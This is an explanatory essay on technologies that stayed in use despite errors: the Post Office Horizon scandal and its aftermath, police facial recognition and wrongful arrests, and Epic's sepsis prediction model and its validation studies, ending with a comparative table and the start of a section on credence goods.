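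By autumn 2025, compensation schemes had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people (Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*). Most of them had never been convicted, but many had paid the Post Office money they did not owe, so convictions account for only a small part of the harm. The largest scheme, for people who had paid false shortfalls, closed to new applicants on January 31, 2026. In mid-2026, a committee of MPs urged ministers to settle the scheme's remaining claims by the end of the year (Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) blames the slow, adversarial claims process largely on the Post Office, not just on its lawyers.

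The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, apologised in July 2025 and said that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office (2025)). Fujitsu has also apologised. Its European head, Paul Patterson, told MPs in January 2024 that the company had known about bugs early on, had helped with prosecutions, and had a moral obligation to contribute to compensation. More than two years later, the MPs' committee was still asking Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately".

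### The inquiry and the law in late 2026

The government set up a public inquiry in 2020 under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge. It heard 298 witnesses over 226 days (Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*). The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the effects on operators and their families. Williams found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He made 19 recommendations, including free legal advice for people claiming under the shortfall scheme (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025)).

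The other five volumes will cover Horizon from its origins onwards and are likely to contain the fullest account of who was responsible. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), dated July 8, Williams wrote that he would publish them together but was still "some months away". He had begun sending warning letters to the people and organisations he intended to criticise, who have a right to respond first. The volumes do not appear to have come out since.

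Parliament has moved quickly to undo the convictions but not to change the presumption that helped prosecutors obtain them. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform. It proposed that the reform cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Academics who replied, including Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, wanted prosecutors to have to show that software was reliable. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the replies, but its website still had none in September 2026.

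Successive governments have worried that a stricter rule could cause long delays, because almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence. This is a serious objection to bringing back section 69, which would now cover every email and text message. It is weaker against a rule limited to software that calculates or decides something, especially if the prosecution has to prove reliability only when the defence raises a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, another of the operators' long-standing supporters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt".

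In February 2026, peers tried to restore section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill. In March they proposed a more flexible replacement that would have allowed unchallenged computer evidence. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew that amendment on March 10, after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that she would address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure (Parallel Parliament). The bill became law in April without the amendment.

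The May 1 agenda of the committee that writes those rules listed computer evidence only under the rules on hearsay, meaning statements made outside court (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026)). *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the hearsay rules. English criminal courts therefore still presume that a computer was working unless someone produces evidence that it was not.

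Before Horizon, some branches used an accounting program called Capture, and the government has agreed to compensate people harmed by the program's errors. But Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the Post Office was defending a conviction based on Capture in the first such case to reach the Court of Appeal. The woman it had prosecuted was already dead, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

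## Facial recognition in police investigations

American police have used facial recognition to arrest people who had nothing to do with the crime, even though the best software rarely makes a mistake with a good photograph. *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, published by CBS News in June 2026, reports more than a dozen such arrests in recent years. Horizon produced false shortfalls because the software was faulty, but in the best-documented facial recognition cases, police searched with a poor picture or treated the result as proof. Better software would fix only part of that.

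### How a search works

A detective usually starts with a picture of an unknown offender, often a still from a security camera. The search then takes five steps:

1. The software finds the face in the picture and lines it up.
2. A neural network turns the face into a template, a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it to give similar lists for two photographs of the same person.
3. The software compares this template with the template of every photograph in a database, such as a state's mugshots or driving licences, and gives each pair a similarity score.
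4. It ranks the photographs by score.
5. An examiner looks through the top of the list and picks the person who seems to match, or nobody.

There are two ways to decide who appears on the list, according to slides by Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition testing at NIST (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*). An airport gate needs an automatic answer, so its operator sets a threshold and ignores every score below it. An investigator may instead ask for the eight best candidates, however low their scores. That makes sense if a careful person will check them, but the search then returns candidates even when the offender is not in the database.

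Facial recognition scores are easy to misread. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that they are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale. Robert Dillon, a Florida man, sued several police agencies in June 2026 over an arrest that he blames on the technology (ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026)). Local television had reported that the software rated him a 93 percent match, which does not mean there was a 93 percent chance that he was the offender.

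### Ten strangers in a database of ten million

Even a tiny error rate matters when the software makes millions of comparisons. If a database holds *N* people and the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *m*, then on average:

**false candidates per search = *N* × *m***

Suppose a database has ten million faces and the software makes one false match per million comparisons. A search will return about ten false matches. If the offender is also in the database and the software finds him, the list has about eleven names and one is right. Otherwise, every name is wrong, and the detective can't tell from the list which has happened. The false match rate would have to fall to one in 100 million to produce only one false match in every ten searches.

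The best systems can do very well on this measure with good photographs. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15 percent of the people who were in the database, at a threshold where only one in 1,000 searches for people not in the database produced a false match. If police ran 1,000 searches at that standard and the offender was in the database in just 10 of them, the software would find about ten offenders and wrongly match about one other person. Roughly nine in ten matches would be right. Police would still need other evidence, but such a match would be a far better lead than a polygraph or a bite mark.

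### What NIST's tests show

To show the software's power, Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a database with 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, even when the search photograph showed his head turned 90 degrees from the camera. In a similar demonstration with algorithms from about 2023, the hardest pose he listed was a 60-degree turn.

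He writes that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database in a photograph that is not too old, and the probe picture is unaltered and reasonably clear. There are several other exceptions, including twins. A detective with a blurry still of a stranger can't be sure of meeting most of these conditions.

Poor pictures make the software miss the right person and can also make it match the wrong one. Grother shows a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels producing a high similarity score against a different person's face, and both kinds of error rise as a head turns away from the camera. In older NIST results, 233 of 503 algorithms were more than 99 percent accurate at comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph, but none reached 99 percent with unposed ones, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face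 Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

Accuracy also depends on who is in the picture. In 2019, NIST found that for many but not all algorithms, false matches varied between demographic groups much more than missed matches did. One algorithm in Grother's 2026 slides wrongly matched two young men about once in 24,000 comparisons if both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. The threshold was the same for both groups, because a system usually can't adjust it to the person in the picture.

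In database searches, the gap can be even wider. In one example from NIST, searches for East Asian women returned false matches about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave the software more chances to confuse them, but this explains only a small part of the difference. With another algorithm, the rate was never more than three times that for Eastern European women, so a police force can avoid much of the problem by choosing its software carefully.

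### The arrest of Robert Williams

On January 9, 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on his front lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose lawyers helped represent him, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false face match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his version of the investigation. Detroit later settled without admitting liability, so the details were never tested at trial.

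In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop. The cameras filmed him from above and never caught his face clearly. Five months later a detective sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned an old photograph of Williams from an expired driving licence. His newer licence photograph was also on file but did not come up as a likely match, which should have made someone suspicious. The report on the search stated in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and not probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

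Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case, put Williams's current licence photograph in a line-up with five others. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but Bussa could not get the shop's employees to take part, so he turned to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. Another detective told her that facial recognition had already produced a match. She compared the six photographs with a still from the same video and chose Williams.

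The contractor's identification added almost nothing to the search result, because she had repeated the software's comparison using the same poor footage. Bussa requested a warrant that day. According to the complaint, he told the magistrate about a facial recognition "hit" and a line-up identification but did not mention that the woman who made the identification was not an eyewitness. Williams had been driving home from work outside Detroit, but Bussa never checked his whereabouts.

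An eyewitness identification is weaker evidence when police found the suspect through a face search. When detectives find a suspect through a fingerprint or a phone record, an innocent suspect probably won't look much like the offender, so a witness picking him out is useful evidence. But a face search selects people who look like the offender. If it selects the wrong man, he is likely to be the closest likeness in the line-up, and an honest witness may well choose him too. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking after a face search produced her photograph and the victim picked it out of a line-up.

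James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time of Williams's arrest, called Bussa's work "sloppy". He also estimated that if the police relied on the technology alone, it would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. This doesn't contradict NIST's results, because Craig was describing how often a police search leads to the right person, which depends on the pictures and on whether the offender is in the database.

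### The Detroit settlement

Detroit paid Williams $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. It also accepted rules that a federal court can enforce until June 2028. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) reproduces them in full. They deal with nearly every step that went wrong:

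- Police may search only in cases of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or serious home invasion. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve any lead.
- They may not arrest anyone on the strength of a lead alone, or of a lead plus a line-up.
- Before holding a photo line-up, they need reliable evidence from another source that the suspect committed the crime.
- Only people who saw the offender in person may view the line-up. The officer running it must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the search.
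- If prosecutors bring charges, police must give them a report on the search, including any weaknesses in the picture.

The report must also include a warning that a result "will always be false" if the offender's photograph is not in the database. The third rule is probably the most important, because it prevents police from treating a resemblance as its own confirmation.

The settlement also required the police to audit arrests that followed face searches between 2017 and August 2023. If they find an arrest made without independent evidence, they must tell the prosecutor, but the agreement doesn't require them to tell the person they arrested. The FBI's first reviews of hair and bullet evidence had the same weakness. The rules apply only to Detroit, but roughly 580 agencies and their subdivisions have access to the state's photo database, according to records obtained by EFF, a digital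 rights group.

### When officers treat a lead as proof

Other police departments have made arrests like Williams's. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on 23 departments that had kept sufficiently detailed records of their searches. Fifteen of them had arrested people on the software's suggestion, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime, mostly against their own policies. One officer had written of a "100% match". These departments were not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

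More cases emerged in 2026. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers in Florida who treated candidate matches as probable cause. A Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after police in North Dakota relied on a false match, according to her lawsuit (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

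The count of a little over a dozen includes only arrests that someone traced to a facial recognition search and made public, so it may be a small part of the true number or most of it.

### Why mistakes stay hidden

Many defendants never learn that police used facial recognition. When Williams first complained, PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* (2020) noted that he was unusual in finding out. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers often concealed the searches by using phrases such as "investigative means".

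In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people, mostly public defenders (lawyers for Americans too poor to hire one), about facial recognition and other forensic software, such as programs that interpret mixtures of DNA. Some suspected police of concealing face searches. One said that officers would mention an eyewitness identification but not how they had found the person they showed the witness.

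Defence lawyers who do learn of a search may find few records of it. One told Jin and Salehi that officers had to keep only a screenshot of the first eight results, although the system returned about 200. The rest might include the real offender. In 2018 a Florida appeals court upheld the conviction of Willie Lynch, who had never seen the other candidates from the search that identified him. The court reasoned that he could not show that any of them looked like him. The Post Office's operators faced much the same problem when courts expected them to point out faults in a system they could not inspect.

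Companies add to the secrecy by claiming that their code, and even descriptions of how it works, are trade secrets. One interviewee described a non-disclosure agreement so strict that, read literally, it would bar an expert who found a fault in a company's software from telling the court without the company's permission. Companies may have good commercial reasons to keep code from competitors, but a judge can protect it with an order limiting who sees it.

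The label "investigative lead" is supposed to protect suspects, but it can also keep the software from being examined. Admissibility hearings, such as those under *Daubert*, cover only evidence that a party wants to use at trial. If prosecutors present the eyewitness and leave out the facial recognition search, the defence usually can't get a hearing on the software. One public defender asked judges to extend these hearings to investigative searches, and most refused. But in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give Francisco Arteaga details of the search that had led police to him, including the software's error rates.

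Even a successful challenge may reveal little. Several interviewees said that when they came close to testing forensic software in court, prosecutors withdrew the evidence or offered a plea deal too good to refuse. Lawyers must do what is best for their client, but the next defendant then has to start the challenge again. As with roadside drug kits, a guilty plea can end a case before anyone checks the result.

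These accounts come from a small group with an obvious point of view, and Jin and Salehi did not interview police, prosecutors or judges. But the accounts explain how a department could honestly believe that its searches cause no wrongful arrests. New York's police once said they knew of none in the city. In April 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition search and a line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

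### The police case

Police say that facial recognition solves crimes that would otherwise go unsolved, and sometimes it does. In 2018 a man who had shot and killed five people at a newspaper office in Annapolis, Maryland, refused to give his name. Police identified him by searching with a photograph taken in custody, under conditions close to the ideal ones in Grother's list. The technology can also help the innocent. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged with vehicular homicide, was cleared after his lawyers used it to find a witness who had pulled him from the passenger seat.

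In 2019, New York's police reported 9,850 search requests and 2,510 possible matches, 68 of them in murder cases. These figures don't measure how many crimes the searches helped solve. To assess the benefit, a department would have to record how many leads were later confirmed by other evidence and how many were wrong, and estimate how many of the cases it would have solved anyway.

Britain has better data, at least on live facial recognition. Police park a van fitted with cameras in a busy street, and software compares the faces of everyone who walks past with a watchlist of wanted people. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reported a test of the system used by London's Metropolitan Police. At one setting, the system recognised 89 percent of the people on the watchlist who walked past. With a watchlist of 10,000, it raised a false alert for about one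 in 6,000 other passers-by.

The Metropolitan Police, who use a stricter setting, reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. They made 962 arrests and recorded ten false alerts out of about 2,000, so more than 99 percent were right. That is impressive when almost nobody who walks past is wanted. It helps that the watchlist is thousands of times smaller than a national photo database, and that officers can ask the person in front of them for identification. The figures don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed.

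Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten people are too few to measure the size of any bias, but the pattern fits NIST's findings. Officers can also trust an alert too much. In 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, outside London Bridge station after an alert. He says they kept him for more than 20 minutes and demanded his fingerprints even after he showed them identification.

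British police have a worse record with searches of stored photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of the algorithm used with the national police database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced false matches for 0.04 percent of white people, 4 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people. The *Guardian* and Liberty Investigates then reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold for a match to reduce this bias, but reversed the decision after forces complained. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 percent to 14 percent. Some of the lost matches were presumably useful leads, but the forces treated more possible matches as a benefit without showing how many were correct.

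### New limits and wider use in 2025 and 2026

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. The ban does not cover searches of recorded images, such as the one that led police to Williams. In Britain, by contrast, the government announced in January 2026 that it would increase the number of live facial recognition vans from 10 to 50, while it was still consulting on a law to govern their use.

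The United States has no general federal law on police use of facial recognition. At least 20 jurisdictions had banned it by 2023, according to Williams's complaint, and some states limit it or require other evidence before an arrest. But in 2025 immigration officers began scanning people's faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Detroit's rules forbid its police from using mobile facial recognition or checking anyone's immigration status with the technology.

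American courts have started to consider whether officers are liable for ignoring warnings about facial recognition. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a false match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the department's policy already treated a match only as a lead. On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects police from such suits. The ruling does not bind other courts, and Osorio still has to prove his case.

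## An algorithm for predicting sepsis in hospitals

Patients may die if hospital software that predicts sepsis misses a case, or if it raises so many false alarms that staff stop paying attention. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. More than 1.7 million Americans develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or leave for hospice care, according to *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022).

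Antibiotics and fluids work best early, but the first signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also appear in many milder illnesses. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an hour's delay in treatment raises mortality by 4 percent, while CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* gives an 8 percent fall in survival. A few hours' warning could therefore save many lives, provided it came before doctors had noticed the sepsis themselves.

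### How the model reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells software that hospitals use to keep patients' records. By 2021, 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built a model to predict sepsis from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model, released in 2018, is a statistical formula that weighs items in a patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

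Hundreds of hospitals turned on Epic's sepsis model. They already ran Epic's records software, so they could add the model without finding a new supplier or connecting another company's product to their patient data. They also had a reason to want it, since federal agencies judge hospitals partly on sepsis. Hospitals probably ask fewer questions about the evidence for a new feature in software they already use than for a separate purchase.

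Epic had tested the model itself, but as late as 2021, researchers wrote that "no independent validations have been published to date" (quoted in ACSH's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*).

### The University of Michigan study

In June 2021, Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 stays at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent.

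The accuracy index was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. With alerts set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent of them. Only 12 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 percent of all patients, so an alert was only weak evidence that a patient had it.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a higher threshold would suit busy doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases at the low threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The choice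 of threshold also cannot explain the index of 0.63, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

The model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, and Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have caught them in real use. To find each of these patients, staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients. Some hospitals might accept that. But the study used old records, so it could not show whether an alert would have changed anyone's treatment.

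The Michigan hospital was also a hard place to predict sepsis. In a later study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The 2021 result was therefore not a fair estimate of how well the model works at every hospital, but it did show that Epic's figures were unreliable at some.

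### How a model can score well by following the doctors

Singh said the two sides had defined sepsis differently, and did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had treated the time a clinician intervened as the onset of sepsis. In effect, he explained, Epic had built a model to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when.

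Including antibiotic orders in the model's inputs made this worse. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order raises the model's score at 12:15, and at 1:00 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who checks the scores against that definition will credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the score rose only because the doctor already suspected sepsis. Machine learning researchers call this label leakage.

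In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much the later scores affected the model's accuracy, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated accuracy three times, each time excluding more of the later scores. The last calculation used only scores from before the first sign that doctors were testing for sepsis or treating it: an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

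| Scores counted | Accuracy index | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of testing or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5 percent of all the patients had sepsis, so by the last measure, which was the closest to the model's purpose, choosing patients at random would have done as well as the model. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the definition.

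Leakage explains only part of the fall. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its index fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Prediction is harder for any model early in a stay, when there is less information about the patient. But the index for Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, and that difference is the best evidence that Epic's model relied on clinicians' suspicions.

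Epic responded that other organisations had studied the same model in practice and published benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. One before-and-after study found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44 percent lower after an alert based on the model was introduced. But Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that staff watching for sepsis diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive.

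### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. So the study can't have prompted the redesign, though it may have influenced it. The new model used an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, instead of billing codes. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it.

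Wong, Currey and colleagues, including Singh, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the old version running silently alongside it (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version did better at every site. Its index ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With alerts set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly double the old version's figures. Michigan again had the lowest results.

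The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that borrowed another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more alerts than it expected. The researchers also had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers early scores unreliable without one. These patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

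A subtler problem is that a model already in use can affect the diagnoses it is tested against. Under Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a doctor has ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs are failing. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which is reassuring. But the definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis went untreated, the ones an early warning system most needs to find.

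Dutta and colleagues avoided the first difficulty by running the new model for nearly six months at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing its scores to staff. Its index was 0.89 over 198,494 visits. At a threshold that caught 82 percent of sepsis cases, the model flagged one visit in five, and 11 percent of those flags were correct. Half of the correct flags came at least 3.4 hours ahead.

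They also repeated the check for leakage. The index changed little when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, and they concluded that performance did not drop significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, the index fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although another measure, which gives more weight to whether alerts are right, improved. Some leakage may therefore remain, but 0.75 is still well above the old model's 0.47.

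The new version's measured performance also depends on what researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it at three hospitals near Boston without training it on local patients. Using one score per stay, as most studies do, they got an index of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the index fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

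The second method is closer to what a ward nurse experiences. Hospitals can spare staff repeated alerts by muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, but an early false alarm can then mute a later alert that would have mattered. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this muting, the index fell to 0.53.

### Whether the alerts save lives

A model can predict sepsis well without helping anyone if doctors ignore its alerts or would have acted anyway. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (2022), by Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues, followed about 590,000 patients at five hospitals that used TREWS, a rival system that began at Johns Hopkins University. The study focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the rate of death in hospital was 3.3 percentage points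 lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

This is much better evidence than an accuracy index, because it concerns deaths and the alerts came before treatment. It still doesn't show that TREWS caused the difference. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, but staff responded to some more quickly than others. Wards that respond quickly may be better staffed, and a patient who gets a quick response may have a more obvious infection that is easier to treat. The researchers could adjust only for differences that were in the records. To find out whether the system saves lives, hospitals would have to switch it on for a random selection of patients or wards and leave it off for the rest.

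There is less evidence about how the second version of Epic's model affects deaths. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure this effect, and Dutta and colleagues could not have measured it because no clinician saw the scores in their study.

### How American device rules treat sepsis alerts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress took certain "clinical decision support" programs out of its hands. To escape device regulation, a program must meet four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out:

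- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The agency considers a sepsis alarm a device because the alarm fails the last two conditions. A doctor responding to an emergency has little time to examine the reasons behind an alert, and people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine.

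The agency revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, and made a small correction on January 29. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation". The agency did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). It now does not regulate some programs that offer a single recommendation, such as one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble. If the same program predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours, it would still be regulated as a device. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), did not consider the revision a fundamental deregulatory shift. The revision changed nothing important for sepsis alerts.

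In practice the rule has had little effect on the most widely used product. On April 30, 2026, nearly 14 months after receiving the application, the agency cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS (FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026)). Bayesian Health (2026) called it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared this way. If that is right, Epic's models had been scoring patients around the clock in hundreds of hospitals for years without that clearance. The guidance is not binding, although the law it interprets is.

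This kind of clearance means that the agency found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, not that it had proof that the device saves lives. According to the summary published by Innolitics (2026), staff may not use the device as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis, and the company has not validated it for children or for women in labour.

### Why the correction took years instead of decades

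Epic replaced its first sepsis model about four years after releasing it. Courts kept accepting bite-mark comparison for far longer after the first serious doubts about it, and much of the difference comes from record-keeping. A hospital records patients' temperatures, blood tests, treatments and deaths whether or not an algorithm is running, and Epic's software also stored the model's scores, so Singh's team could test the model on 38,000 stays without setting up an experiment. The definition of sepsis is disputed. At Mass General Brigham, between 1.2 and 2.9 percent of visits qualified, depending on which of three definitions the researchers used. Even so, hospital records let researchers judge, imperfectly, whether each patient had sepsis.

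University hospitals also employ people whose job is to publish such findings and whose income did not depend on the model. The hospitals themselves suffered some of the harm from its errors. False alarms wasted their staff's time, and doctors ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. By contrast, a police force may suffer no consequences when it arrests the wrong man because of a drug kit's result.

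Epic replaced the model through an ordinary software release. It could defend the old version in public while building the new one, and it had no convictions to reopen. This made the change easier, but also meant nobody had to work out whether the old alerts had harmed patients.

The replacement has spread slowly. In August 2025, three years after its release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 organisations were still using the first, according to figures Epic gave to Wong and colleagues. Switching takes work. At Mass General Brigham, staff matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 past visits. A small hospital may have nobody to do this, or to find out how badly its current alerts perform.

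## What kept these technologies in use

Economists, sociologists and psychologists have offered several explanations for why people keep using things that work badly. The table gives the facts needed to test those explanations. It has ten rows because two of the eight cases each involve two technologies.

| Technology | Who chose it | Who bore most of its errors | Whether users learned of errors | Who profited | What the alternative would have cost |
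|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygraph screening | Security agencies | Honest staff and applicants | Rarely | Examiners and their schools | Full background checks, which cost far more |
| Bite marks | Police and prosecutors | Defendants | Rarely, until DNA testing | Dentists hired as experts | DNA tests where saliva survived, or a weaker case |
| Hair comparison | FBI and state laboratories | Defendants | Rarely, until DNA testing | Examiners | A DNA test on each hair |
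| Bullet lead | The FBI | Defendants | No | Very few people | Losing the evidence |
| Old signs of arson | Fire investigators | People who survived fires | Rarely | Trainers and expert witnesses | Laboratory tests, and more fires left unexplained |
| Fake bomb detectors | Iraqi officials | People near missed bombs | Rarely | The seller, middlemen and corrupt officials | Slower searches by hand or with dogs |
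| Roadside drug kits | Police departments | People under arrest | Rarely | Kit makers | A laboratory test and weeks of waiting |
| Horizon | The Post Office | Branch operators | Yes, in part | Fujitsu | An independent review and a halt to prosecutions |
| Facial recognition | Police departments | People wrongly matched | Seldom | Software companies | Slower detective work, or no lead |
| First sepsis model | Hospitals | Patients and ward staff | Yes, where someone checked | Epic | A rival product and the work of connecting it |

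### Goods whose quality buyers cannot judge

A driver whose car runs again after a repair still can't tell whether it needed the expensive part. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) called such purchases credence goods. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) contrasts them with clothes, which shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it.

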